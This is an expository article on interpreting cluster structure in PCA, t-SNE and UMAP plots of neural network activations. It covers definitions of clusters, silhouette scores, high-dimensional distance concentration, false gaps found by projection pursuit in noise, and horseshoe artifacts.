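# Interpreting cluster structure in low-dimensional projections of neural network activations

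## Activations, projections and what counts as a cluster

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes in. Researchers who want to know what a network has learned often collect these activations for many inputs, project them into two dimensions and look for groups of points. Sometimes the groups match recognisable categories, such as languages or topics, and sometimes no groups are visible. Researchers may draw conclusions about the model in either case, but how well the plot supports them depends on the projection method and on the definition of "cluster", which is not fully settled.

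### From prompts to a picture

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes one vector per token. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), which describes a tool for inspecting image models, instead uses "activation" for a single number, the extent to which one neuron fires. In that usage, a layer's output for an image is a block of activations, with two axes for position and a third for channels. Flattening the block into a list gives a vector, so the same geometry applies.

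Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 prompts through a language model and records the layer 20 activation at the last token of each. If the layer is 4,096 numbers wide, the result is a table with 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Just as two numbers fix a point on a page, each row fixes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the full space, and the prompts form a cloud of points. A different layer or token would give a different cloud. Embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors for search, produce similar clouds whose points typically have 384 to 3,072 coordinates (Lopez Fune, 2026, *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces*).

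People cannot look directly at 4,096 dimensions, but they easily see patterns in two. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) attribute the appeal of scatter plots to the way viewers effortlessly take nearby dots as similar and dots in separate areas as distinct. This makes plots useful for finding things nobody was looking for, and the reviewers found clusters of retracted papers this way in their own work. It also makes false impressions hard to dismiss, and they advise against resting any definitive claim on a two-dimensional plot alone. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted citations in 21,249 publications outside computer science, where t-SNE, PCA and UMAP were the three most cited methods, and then read 71 papers closely. Misinterpretation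 was common, especially in the conclusions authors drew from the plots.

PCA, or principal component analysis, is a linear projection: each plot coordinate is a weighted sum of the original coordinates. It finds the direction along which the cloud spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. For points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with mean $\bar x$ in $D$ dimensions, these directions are the eigenvectors $u_k$ of the covariance matrix $C$:

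$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)(x_i-\bar x)^{\top},\qquad C\,u_k=\lambda_k u_k,\qquad \lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_D .$$

The eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along direction $u_k$, and a point's $k$-th plot coordinate is $u_k^{\top}(x_i-\bar x)$. The explained variance of a two-dimensional plot is $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D)$, the share of the total variance that the plot captures.

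The share of variance explained by the first two principal components varies widely between datasets. De Bodt and colleagues ran PCA on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into 768-dimensional vectors, and the first two components explained 6.6% of the variance. The figure was 49.1% for a set of mouse brain cells, after preprocessing, and 5.8% for 3,450 human genotypes. In the genotype data, one group of people overlapped with others on the two-dimensional plot but separated from them along the third component.

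Neighbour embeddings, such as t-SNE and UMAP, nonlinearly place points so that near neighbours in the full space stay near each other on the plot. They are not designed to preserve distances, so the distance between two groups on the plot has no fixed relation to the distance between them in the original data.

### Four meanings of "cluster"

Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that they should not expect one, because people group data for different purposes and each purpose calls for different properties. His companion chapter, *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015), lists thirteen such properties, including small distances inside a group, large distances between groups, connected regions of high density, and roughly equal sizes. Some of these conflict. For example, a connected dense region can be long and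 winding, with points at opposite ends far apart. So the loose working definition of a cluster as a group of points closer to one another than to the rest, under a stated distance, must be made more precise before anyone can test it. Four more precise versions matter for plots of activations.

In one sense, a cluster is a group of points separated from the others by a *gap*, or empty space. A group is separated in this way if, for some length $r$, point-to-point hops shorter than $r$ connect all its members but no hop that short leads out of the group.

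A weaker definition requires only *dense regions* with thinner ones between them. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023), a survey of the aims of cluster analysis, distinguishes clusters that are areas of high density from clusters that are areas surrounded by near-zero density. The sum of two equally large bell curves of the same width has a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. At four standard deviations it has two peaks, which meets the first definition, and the density halfway between them is about 27% of the peak density. The dip is real, but points will appear in it given enough samples, so any gap in a small sample will close as the sample grows.

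Two classes of activations, such as those from prompts labelled as true and false statements, are *linearly separable* if a hyperplane (a flat surface, the many-dimensional version of a line across a page) can put one class on each side. Formally, some weights $w$ and threshold $t$ give $w^{\top}x>t$ for every point in one class and $w^{\top}x<t$ for every point in the other. The gap between the classes can be arbitrarily small. Researchers look for such a hyperplane by training a linear probe, which needs controls because, with more coordinates than points, a hyperplane exists for almost any labelling.

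The last version is *compactness*: tight groups, far apart relative to their width. Its usual measure is the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced as a way to judge a grouping once somebody has one. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its mean distance to the other members of its own group. Let $b(i)$ be its mean distance to the members of another group, taking whichever other group makes this smallest. Then

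$$s(i)=\frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}} .$$

Each point's score ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means the point is much closer to its own group than to any other. A score near 0 means it lies between two groups, and a negative score means it is on average closer to another group than to its own. A point alone in its group gets 0 by convention. The score for the whole grouping is the average over all points.

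Rousseeuw's example uses twelve countries, which students in a Belgian political science class had rated for dissimilarity. Dividing the countries into two groups gave an average silhouette width of 0.28, and three groups gave 0.33, so three looked better. In the two-group version India scored −0.04, which is close to zero and puts it about midway between the groups. Rousseeuw's warning about outliers still applies. If seven points are identical and an eighth is far away, splitting them into seven and one gives an average of 0.88, which looks like very strong cluster structure but results from a single outlier.

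The relevant meaning of "cluster" depends on the claim. To argue that a later layer could pick out false statements with a weighted sum, a researcher only needs to show linear separability. The claim that a model represents languages as discrete categories requires a gap between them, or at least a dip in density.

### Where the meanings disagree

All four meanings of "cluster" agree on round, well-separated blobs, which is probably why people seldom say which one they mean. The meanings disagree in the following three cases.

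The first example has two half-circles of radius 1. One is the upper half of a circle centered at the origin, and the other is the lower half of a circle centered at (1, 0.5), so one end of each sits inside the curve of the other. The second has points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with those below 0.5 labeled "low" and the rest "high". The third has three tight blobs of equal size at −3, 0 and 3 on a line, and the outer two share a label. The silhouette values below follow from the formula, using Euclidean distance.

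| Case | Gap | Separate dense regions | Hyperplane separates the labels | Average silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking crescents | yes | yes | no | 0.34 |
| One gradient cut at its midpoint | no | no | yes | 0.63 |
| One class on both sides of another | yes, three groups | yes, three | no | 0.33 for the two classes, near 1 for the three blobs |

The two crescents are visibly separate. Each has 500 points spaced about 0.006 apart, and the gap between the crescents is 0.5 at its narrowest, about 80 times wider than that spacing. Yet the point at the inner tip of the lower crescent is on average 1.27 from the points in its own crescent and only 0.76 from those in the other, which gives it a silhouette score of −0.40. No straight line separates the crescents, because that tip lies inside the area the upper crescent encloses.

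Clustering algorithms differ in the same way. *k*-means, which divides points into *k* groups by assigning each to the nearest group average, cuts across the crescents. In the tests in *Round-Trip KNN Clustering* (2026), it scored 0.48 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true groups and 0 means chance, even though it was given the correct number of groups. On two concentric rings it scored almost exactly 0. Methods that follow chains of neighbours or dense regions recovered both shapes, but they can also fail. In one of two harder tests of connectivity, the density method DBSCAN, at its best-scoring setting, broke the data into 15 clusters and labelled 204 points as noise.

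*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan et al., 2025) describes how using the silhouette score to choose the number of groups fails on crescent-shaped data. Splitting each crescent into short arcs raises the average score, so the procedure reports too many clusters. The score is also biased toward large groups. Points in a small group next to a large one have a low $b(i)$, the mean distance to points in the nearest other group, and merging the two groups can raise the average.

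The gradient is the more worrying case for anyone studying activations, because many of the properties people label (sentiment, formality, how likely a statement is to be true) plausibly come in degrees. The points are spaced the same at 0.5, where the gradient is cut, as everywhere else. Yet a hyperplane separates the two halves perfectly, and they score 0.63, almost double the score of the crescents, which have a real gap between them. A point in the middle of the lower half, at 0.25, is on average 0.125 from the points in its own half and 0.5 from those in the other, which gives it a score of 0.75. Only points close to the cut score near zero.

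No choice of threshold fixes this. The silhouette score can't be used to decide between one group and two, because $b(i)$ is defined only when there are at least two groups. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Selection for k-means Clustering* (2018) compared several ways of choosing the number of clusters, and the silhouette was the only one that couldn't tell one cluster from more than one, though it otherwise did very well. Partitioning algorithms add to the problem because, as Rousseeuw pointed out, they return *k* groups whatever the data are like. If an analyst runs *k*-means on data that form a continuous gradient and then computes the silhouette, both steps will seem to confirm a division that the analyst imposed by choosing *k*.

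The split class shows why a labelled class is not the same as a cluster. When the three blobs are coloured by label, the outer class looks incoherent, with a silhouette near 0, even though each half of it is very tight. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) examines a real dataset whose "abnormal" class fell into two dense regions under t-SNE, and into one large and two small regions along a principal component. It concludes that those labels should not be used to evaluate clustering algorithms. In image models, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues show plots of activations in which pictures of dogs form several clusters while different species of shark share one.

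Conversely, a meaningful class may leave no trace in the geometry. Hennig gives the example of sex in an attitude survey, where men's and women's answers may not differ at all, let alone form two clusters. So when points coloured by label don't form separate groups on a plot of activations, the plot may still be accurate, because the classes may not be separate in the activations either.

### The choice of distance

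Gaps, density and compactness all depend on how distance is measured, and the two common choices can give different clusters from the same points. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, measured from the origin, so it ignores their lengths.

Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can group the same vectors differently. Let A and B point due east with lengths 1 and 10, and let C and D point 30 degrees north of east, also with lengths 1 and 10. A and C are 0.52 apart, B and D are 5.2 apart, and A and B are 9 apart, so Euclidean distance groups the vectors by length, into {A, C} and {B, D}. Cosine similarity compares only direction, so it treats A and B as identical, and likewise C and D, which gives {A, B} and {C, D}. Both groupings are valid, but Lopez Fune notes that the length of an embedding vector may reflect things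 like word frequency and not meaning, which is a reason to prefer cosine when studying meaning. If a researcher first rescales every vector to length 1, both measures rank neighbours identically, because squared Euclidean distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

Cosine similarity depends on where the origin is. Shifting all the activations by the same vector leaves the Euclidean distances between them unchanged but alters the angles. For vectors whose coordinates are independent random counts with mean 3 (a Poisson distribution, one of seven that Lopez Fune tested), the typical cosine between two unrelated vectors settles at 0.75. Subtracting the mean lowers this to about 0. A cosine of 0.75 between two activations may therefore reflect only the offset they share with all the others. PCA subtracts the mean first and measures spread in Euclidean terms, so a PCA plot and a cosine-based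 UMAP plot of the same activations start from different geometries, in addition to PCA being linear and UMAP nonlinear.

### Why distances in high dimensions are nearly equal

With thousands of coordinates, all the distances in a cloud tend to become alike. The squared distance between two points is a sum with one term per coordinate. If the terms are independent with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then over $m$ coordinates the typical distance grows as $\sqrt{m\mu}$ while its standard deviation stays near $\sigma/(2\sqrt{\mu})$, however large $m$ becomes. Relative to the distance itself, the spread is about

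$$\frac{\sigma}{2\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m}.$$

If coordinates are independent and standard normal, the distance between two points in 768 dimensions is roughly 39.2, plus or minus 1, so almost every pair is about equally far apart. Lopez Fune drew samples of 500 points from each of seven distributions, in 2 to 10,000 dimensions. Once each coordinate had mean 0 and variance 1, the spread of distances shrank in the same way for all seven as the number of dimensions grew.

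Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a more general version that does not require independent coordinates. It concerns the distances from a query point to a fixed number of other points. If the ratio of the distance (or some fixed power of it) to its average has a variance that goes to zero as dimensions increase, then all these ratios converge to 1, and the farthest point ends up at practically the same distance as the nearest. In their simulation with a million evenly scattered points, the farthest point was around ten million times as far away as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in twenty.

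Clusters in 4,096 dimensions can still be meaningful. The same paper shows that the condition for distances to concentrate fails when the data have few underlying degrees of freedom, and that a query inside a tight cluster still has clearly nearest neighbours. Points on a tilted plane in a hundred dimensions behaved just like points in two dimensions. *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality* (2022) also describes families of data that do not concentrate, such as those generated linearly by a few hidden variables. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that even small differences in distance can be reliable, with examples in which the relative contrast between near and far points shrinks to zero but the nearest neighbour is still, with high probability, the right one.

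A compactness score can badly misjudge such data. For example, two groups of points might have independent noise with standard deviation 1 in each of 768 dimensions, and centres 10 apart. The average distance is 39.2 within a group and 40.4 across groups, so the silhouette score is about 0.03, which most readers would take to mean there is no structure. But the centres are ten standard deviations apart along the line that joins them, and a hyperplane halfway between them misclassifies fewer than one point in a million. The hop test for a gap also fails, because with 500 points in each group, some points are farther from their nearest neighbour than the closest two points from different groups are from each other. When most coordinates carry noise, a low silhouette score in the full space is therefore weak evidence against clusters, just as 0.63 on the gradient was weak evidence for them.

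Language-model vectors have some structure, but it is not neatly low-dimensional. Multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all pairwise distances on the plot, failed on the Wikipedia paragraphs. De Bodt and colleagues attribute this to nearly all the distances being similar. Neighbour embeddings avoid the problem by tracking which points are near each other, without trying to reproduce the actual distances.

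### Four kinds of plot to judge

A projection is a false positive if it shows clusters that the full space lacks, and a false negative if it shows none when the full space has them. *Visual Cluster Separation Using High-Dimensional Sharpened Dimensionality Reduction* (2021) says a good projection should avoid both errors, so that well-separated data looks separated and data without cluster structure doesn't appear to have any. Whether a projection makes either error depends on which of the four meanings of "cluster" is used. For example, a plot that splits the gradient at 0.5 is a false positive if clusters are defined by gaps, but not if they are defined by linear separability.

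Linear and nonlinear projections can each show clusters or fail to show them, and the datasets in the review by de Bodt and colleagues illustrate three of these four cases. PCA, a linear method, separates the mouse brain cells into distinct groups of inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neural cells. PCA of the Wikipedia paragraphs shows only a blur, while the nonlinear methods t-SNE and UMAP split the same vectors into numerous islands with recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. If "cluster" means the same thing in both cases, either the PCA plot is a false negative or the t-SNE and UMAP plots are false positives. The recognisable topics are evidence for the islands, but not decisive evidence. t-SNE and UMAP also showed individual clusters in cells from primate brain organoids, which develop continuously over time, and did not show that continuous development.

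The remaining situation is a nonlinear plot without the expected clusters. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) discusses an analyst who expects ten groups from images of the ten handwritten digits and doesn't see them. The plot looks the same whether the data lack the groups, the labels don't match the groups that exist, or the method and its settings lost them.

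## What a gap or a distance in a linear projection proves

If two groups of points on a PCA plot have empty space between them, they are separate in the full space too. The proof takes a few lines. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that, though, and the whole argument from the plot to the model has five steps:

1. The plot is an orthogonal projection, which never makes a distance longer.
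2. On the plot, every point in one group is at least a distance $g$ from every point in the other.
3. Therefore the groups are at least $g$ apart in the full space.
4. New activations of the same two kinds would also fall on opposite sides of the gap.
5. The gap reflects the property the researcher has in mind, such as language or truth, and not some other difference between the prompts, such as their length.

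Steps 1 and 2 guarantee step 3. Steps 4 and 5 concern new data and causes, so they need evidence from outside the plot.

### Why a gap carries over to the full space

Let $W$ be the matrix whose two columns are the plotted directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An activation $x$ then appears on the plot at $W^{\top}x$. (PCA also subtracts the mean, which shifts every point equally and changes no distance.) Let the columns of $V$ be $D-2$ more unit vectors, at right angles to these two and to each other, so that together they span the full space. By Pythagoras,

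$$\|x-y\|^2=\|W^{\top}(x-y)\|^2+\|V^{\top}(x-y)\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the squared distance on the plot. The second is the squared distance in the directions not shown, which can't be negative, so the plot distance is never greater than the true distance. If every pair of points from different groups is at least $g$ apart on the plot, every such pair is at least $g$ apart in the full space. De Bodt and colleagues point out that classical multidimensional scaling of Euclidean distances gives the same picture as PCA, so the same bound holds there.

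A line that separates the groups on the plot corresponds to a hyperplane that separates them in the original activation space. Suppose $u^{\top}z>t$ for every plotted point $z$ in one group and $u^{\top}z<t$ for every point in the other. Because $u^{\top}W^{\top}x=(Wu)^{\top}x$, the weights $w=Wu$ separate the original activations with the same threshold. The vector $Wu$ has the same length as $u$, so the margin is also the same.

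The empty space between groups on the plot also exists in the full space, but the groups may be less compact there. The hop definition of a gap also requires short hops to connect the members of each group, and the hidden directions can lengthen those hops. A group that looks compact on the plot may be widely scattered in the full space, or may be several groups that overlap only in the projection.

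Rescaling the axes changes the guaranteed size of the gap but not its existence. If the plot stretches distances by a factor of at most $s$, a gap of $g$ on the plot guarantees a gap of at least $g/s$ in the full space. Some researchers whiten their data, dividing each principal component by its standard deviation so that all components have variance 1. On a whitened plot of the first two components, $s = 1/\sqrt{\lambda_2}$, where $\lambda_2$ is the original variance of the second component, so with $\lambda_2=0.01$ a gap of 3 guarantees only 0.3. If the axes are instead two unit probe directions with cosine $c$ between them, $s = \sqrt{1+|c|}$, which is at most about 1.41. In all these cases, a line that separates the groups on the plot corresponds to a hyperplane that separates them in the full space, because that part of the proof works for any linear map.

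Scaling every activation to length 1 before the projection is a nonlinear step, so a gap or distance in the projection then proves only that the rescaled vectors are separated. Two original activations that point in quite different directions can still be close together if both are short.

### A real gap can be tiny

The proof does not compare the gap with the spread in the directions not shown. For example, activations might have 4,096 coordinates. In the first, one group is spread evenly from −2 to −1 and the other from 1 to 2. The remaining 4,095 are independent noise with standard deviation 1 in both groups.

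In a plot of the first coordinate, the two groups are separated by a gap of 2 and have an average silhouette of 0.89. In the full space, the average distance is about 90.49 within a group and 90.54 between groups, so the silhouette is about 0.0005. A point's nearest neighbour is only slightly more likely to come from its own group than from the other.

A later layer could still use the gap, since a weighted sum can give zero weight to the 4,095 noisy coordinates. But the model does not keep the two kinds of prompt in distinct regions that are far apart relative to their size.

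### Plot distances are lower bounds

The same proof applies to every other distance on a linear plot. Two points 5 apart on the plot are at least 5 apart in the full space, but two points that coincide on the plot could be any distance apart in the full space.

Explained variance measures how loose these bounds are on average. Over all pairs of points, the mean squared distance in the full space is

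$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=2(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_D),$$

and on the plot it is $2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$. The explained variance is the ratio of the two. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, where it was 6.6%, the typical (root-mean-square) distance in the full space is $1/\sqrt{0.066}$, or 3.9, times the typical distance on the plot. For the mouse brain cells, at 49.1%, the factor is only 1.4.

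These are averages, and a particular pair can be far from them, so comparing distances on a plot is risky. Suppose the centre of the French prompts on a plot is 3 from the Spanish centre and 5 from the Chinese one. The true distances are at least 3 and 5, but the distance to Spanish could be 20 and the distance to Chinese 6, so the plot doesn't show that the model represents French as more like Spanish. A researcher who has the activations can calculate the true distances directly and has little reason to read them off the plot.

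### Choosing a direction that shows a gap

The proof holds for every direction, which answers the main objection to step 4, that somebody may have chosen the direction because it shows a gap. When activations have more coordinates than there are points, a direction that shows a gap between the groups exists for practically any grouping.

To see why, give each of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions an arbitrary label, $y_i=1$ or $y_i=-1$, and look for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ with

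$$w^{\top}x_i+b=y_i\quad\text{for every } i .$$

This is a system of $n$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns. If $n\le d+1$ and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the system always has a solution. So if a researcher tossed a coin to label each of 500 activations in 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto some direction would put all the heads at one point and all the tails at another.

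Cover's counting theorem extends this to larger samples. For $n$ points in general position in $d$ dimensions, the share of all $2^n$ labellings that some hyperplane can separate equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The share is 1 up to $n=d+1$ and one half at $n=2(d+1)$, which is 8,194 points for 4,096 coordinates. In high dimensions, it drops from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around two points per dimension. *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) traces this threshold to work from the 1960s, including Cover's.

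Whether perfect separation is evidence of a link between the labels and the activations depends on the number of dimensions searched. In all 4,096 dimensions, it would be no evidence. But if a researcher first reduces the 500 activations to 50 principal components, ignoring the labels, the chance that a hyperplane separates random labels is less than one in $10^{70}$, so perfect separation in those 50 dimensions would be strong evidence.

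### Gaps in pure noise

A direction chosen at random rarely shows a gap. *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* (Dümbgen and Zerial, 2011) gives the exact conditions under which most low-dimensional projections look like a mixture of spherical Gaussians with a common centre. Roughly, two independently drawn points must be nearly at right angles, and the distribution of their squared lengths, divided by the number of dimensions, must converge as the number of dimensions increases. Many kinds of data meet these conditions, including some that contain clusters. A gap along a direction fixed in advance is therefore surprising, but a gap along one found by searching may not be.

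Statisticians call this kind of search projection pursuit: looking for the projections in which data look least like a bell curve. Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, asked what such a search can find in Gaussian noise, where there is no structure to find. Their answer depends on the ratio of dimensions to points, $d/n$, as both grow:

- If the ratio goes to infinity, some direction can make the noise match any distribution at all.
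- If it settles at a finite value above zero, some non-Gaussian shapes are possible and others are not.
- If it goes to zero, every direction gives a bell curve.

They also found that directions using only a few coordinates always give a bell curve. So a gap in the values of a few neurons across many prompts is much harder to get from noise than a gap along a direction that uses every neuron.

Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, show how to construct these directions. Put the noise points in the columns of a matrix $X$, choose where each should land and list those positions in $a$. When there are no more points than dimensions, the vector

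$$z_0=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}a$$

gives $X^{\top}z_0=a$, so every point lands exactly where intended. The one constraint is that a direction must have length 1. If $z_0$ is shorter than that, adding a component at right angles to all the data makes up the length without moving any projected point. If $z_0$ is longer, the chosen positions are too spread out. With 100 noise points in 1,000 dimensions, Zhang and colleagues aimed for two bumps centred at −2 and 2, each with standard deviation 0.5, and the projection showed both clearly. With 200 dimensions and bumps at −3 and 3, which the theory rules out, none of the directions they tried came close.

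The theorems also bound the width of a false gap. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 and we want a projection that puts half the points at $-s$ and half at $s$. In the limit of large samples, this is possible if $s^2<d/n-1$ and impossible if $s^2>(\sqrt{d/n}+1)^2$. For 500 points in 4,096 dimensions, the two groups can therefore be 5.4 standard deviations apart but not more than 7.7. A decisive-looking gap of five standard deviations in a plot of 500 such activations could therefore be produced from noise alone if the direction was chosen freely.

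More data slowly narrows the widest possible gap. Montanari and Zhou (2022), in *Overparametrized linear dimensionality reductions*, proved that for $n$ points of noise in $d$ dimensions, the least Gaussian one-dimensional projection is at a Wasserstein distance of exactly $\sqrt{d/n}$ from a standard bell curve. This is the root-mean-square distance that points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Opening a gap in the middle of a bell curve means moving every point inside it at least to the nearest edge, so this distance limits the gap's width. With ten points per dimension, a central gap can't be wider than about 1.5 standard deviations, apart from a few stray points. With a hundred, the limit is about 0.7.

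### Existence and search

A direction that separates two groups may exist without anyone being able to find it. If the groups are labelled, standard methods find a separating hyperplane whenever one exists, because the search is a convex problem. Without labels, the search is harder and can go badly wrong. *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* (Grozavescu and Girolami, 2026) studies searches that minimise excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and −2, the lowest possible value, for two equal spikes. It considers data with real groups in a few dimensions and pure noise in the rest. With an even number $n$ of points and at least $n-1$ noise dimensions, some direction made entirely of noise reaches −2. The directions that contain the real groups don't reach it, provided the signal has at most $n-2$ dimensions. An exhaustive search would therefore return two perfect clusters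 that have nothing to do with the real groups.

*Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found* (Montanari and Zhou, 2024) describes a large set of shapes that fast algorithms can extract from noise when the numbers of points and dimensions are comparable. For one-dimensional projections, Huang and colleagues then determined exactly which shapes can be found by a broad class of algorithms that includes many gradient-based methods. For algorithms in this class, a small change to the data changes the resulting direction by at most a proportional amount, and the proportionality factor doesn't grow with the dimension.

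Their result is easiest to picture in its simpler version, which ignores the sign of each projected value. Each projected point is like a particle on a random walk that lasts one unit of time. If the steps always have strength 1, the particles end up in a bell curve, as the points do along a random direction. An algorithm can make the steps stronger or weaker depending on where a particle has been, but the mean squared departure of their strength from 1 must be at most $d/n$ at every moment. For example, it can thin out the middle by strengthening the steps there and weakening them elsewhere. Based on this, Huang and colleagues suggest treating a projection as evidence of real structure if it has a shape that these algorithms can't produce from noise.

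### PCA, labelled directions and the best-looking plot

These results are about what a search can find, and methods differ greatly in how much they search. PCA ignores labels and maximizes variance rather than looking for gaps. Montanari and Zhou's 2022 paper shows that the top principal component of pure noise is the extreme case in their theorem, at a distance of $\sqrt{d/n}$ from the standard bell curve. That distance comes from its greater width, since it is still a bell curve, with standard deviation $1+\sqrt{d/n}$ and no gap.

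Two other common methods use the class labels to choose a direction. The difference-of-means direction runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other. A discriminant direction also accounts for the spread within each class, and with more dimensions than points it can reduce that spread to zero in the projection. The table shows what each method gives for 500 points of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 per coordinate and half the points randomly labelled A and the rest B. The values follow from the formulas above and the usual formula for the variance of an average.

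| Direction | Uses the labels | Typical distance between the means of A and B | Standard deviation within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| First principal component | no | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| Difference of means | yes | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Discriminant with zero spread | yes | 5.4 | 0 |

The difference-of-means direction separates the two groups even in pure noise because it combines the chance differences between their averages in every coordinate. Each difference is typically $2/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.09, but over 4,096 coordinates they add up to a distance of $2\sqrt{4096/500}=5.7$ between the averages. About one point in 500 would be on the wrong side of the midpoint. New points from the same noise would land around the midpoint whatever their label, so plots along labelled directions need held-out data or a comparison with shuffled labels.

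A gap on a PCA plot is much better evidence than an equally wide gap along a direction fitted to labels, but PCA can still mislead if someone looks through many plots and publishes the best one. Suppose a researcher checks the first 20 components at each of 32 layers, 640 axes in all, for a difference between two random groups of equal size. If the axes were independent, the largest difference between the group means would typically be about 0.3 standard deviations with 500 prompts, too small to look like a gap. With only 20 prompts it would be about 1.4, large enough to look like a finding. Picking from a list of axes is far less dangerous than optimising over every direction, but it can still mislead when samples are small.

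PCA does not protect against a mistake at step 5. If all the true statements in a dataset come from one template and all the false ones from another, the first component may well show a wide gap between them. That gap would be real and would probably reappear with new prompts from the same templates, but it might have nothing to do with truth.

### Arches from a smooth gradient

PCA and classical scaling often draw an arch, or horseshoe, when the data vary smoothly along a single property. People may take the two arms for clusters, or the vertical axis for a second property. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, proved that an arch appears when points are evenly spaced along a line but the measure of dissimilarity levels off for distant pairs. They used $1-e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance along the line, so that doubling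 a large distance adds little. If $t$ is a point's position from 0 to 1, its two plot coordinates are approximately proportional to

$$\sin\!\big(3.67\,(t-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\!\big(6.39\,(t-\tfrac12)\big).$$

Along the line, the first coordinate mostly increases, while the second rises and then falls. The tips curl inwards, and the first coordinate peaks at about $t=0.93$, so sorting points by it alone would misplace roughly the last 7% at each end.

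PCA can produce an arch from ordinary Euclidean distances as well. Suppose 101 prompts differ in a single property and are numbered 0 to 100 as it increases. Prompt $i$ has its first $i$ coordinates equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so the distance between prompts $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{|i-j|}$. The two ends are 10 apart, and each is about 7.1 from the middle, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The path bends in the full space because each step is along a new coordinate.

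For a long sequence of this kind, the first two principal components are proportional to $\cos(\pi t)$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$ and explain 61% and 15% of the variance. Since $\cos(2\pi t)=2\cos^2(\pi t)-1$, the first component determines the second, and the plot is a parabola. The second component therefore adds no information about the prompts to the first, although it looks like a separate factor.

Arches and real gaps can appear together. Diaconis and colleagues analysed 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005, measuring the distance between two members by how often they disagreed. A three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party, and PCA applied directly to the votes gave a similar picture. In their model of two separate groups, each with its own gradient, the first component separates the groups and the next two trace the gradients, one for each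 group. The second and third eigenvalues should then be about equal and much smaller than the first. In the voting data, the three were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063. The gap between the parties is a real separation, and the curve within each party orders its members in a way that broadly matches ratings of how liberal they are.

An arch can also make a continuous gradient look like two clusters when only one axis is visible. In the example with the switching coordinates, the prompts are evenly spaced along the property, but along the first component they crowd together at both ends, where the arch turns away from that axis. If the axis is divided into ten equal strips, each end strip holds about 20% of the prompts, while one in the centre holds about 6%. A histogram would have two peaks, even though the prompts are evenly spread along the path in the full space. The proof that relies on projection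 not lengthening distances applies only to empty space between groups, so a dip in density on a linear plot doesn't prove a dip in the full space.

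## What the absence of clusters in a linear projection means

A gap on a PCA plot proves that two groups are separate, but groups with no visible gap can also be separate, because projection can put distant points on the same spot. PCA ranks directions by variance rather than by how well they separate clusters, so a direction that perfectly divides two clusters can rank below dozens that don't separate any.

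### A clean split on the sixth component

Suppose the activations have 4,096 coordinates. In each of five directions their variance is 100, because of factors the researcher isn't interested in, such as prompt length. There are two kinds of prompt in equal numbers, and their mean activations are 10 apart along a sixth direction, at right angles to those five. Within each kind, the variance is 1 in that direction and in each of the remaining 4,090.

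When two equal clusters have means $\Delta$ apart, each mean is $\Delta/2$ from the overall mean, so the split adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them. Here that direction has variance

$$1+\frac{\Delta^2}{4}=1+\frac{10^2}{4}=26 .$$

This is less than 100, so the direction that separates the clusters comes sixth. The explained variance of the first two components is

$$\frac{100+100}{5\times 100+26+4090}=\frac{200}{4616}\approx 4.3\% .$$

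If the five nuisance directions follow bell curves, the plot shows a single round blob with both kinds of prompt mixed throughout. A linear probe along the sixth component, with its threshold halfway between the means, still separates them with fewer than one error in a million prompts. A researcher who looked only at the plot might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

To reach the first two components, the split would need a variance above 100, which means centres at least 19.9 apart. Even a division that a probe reads almost without error can fall well short of that. (t-SNE works from distances and not variances, so its treatment of the same data is a separate question.)

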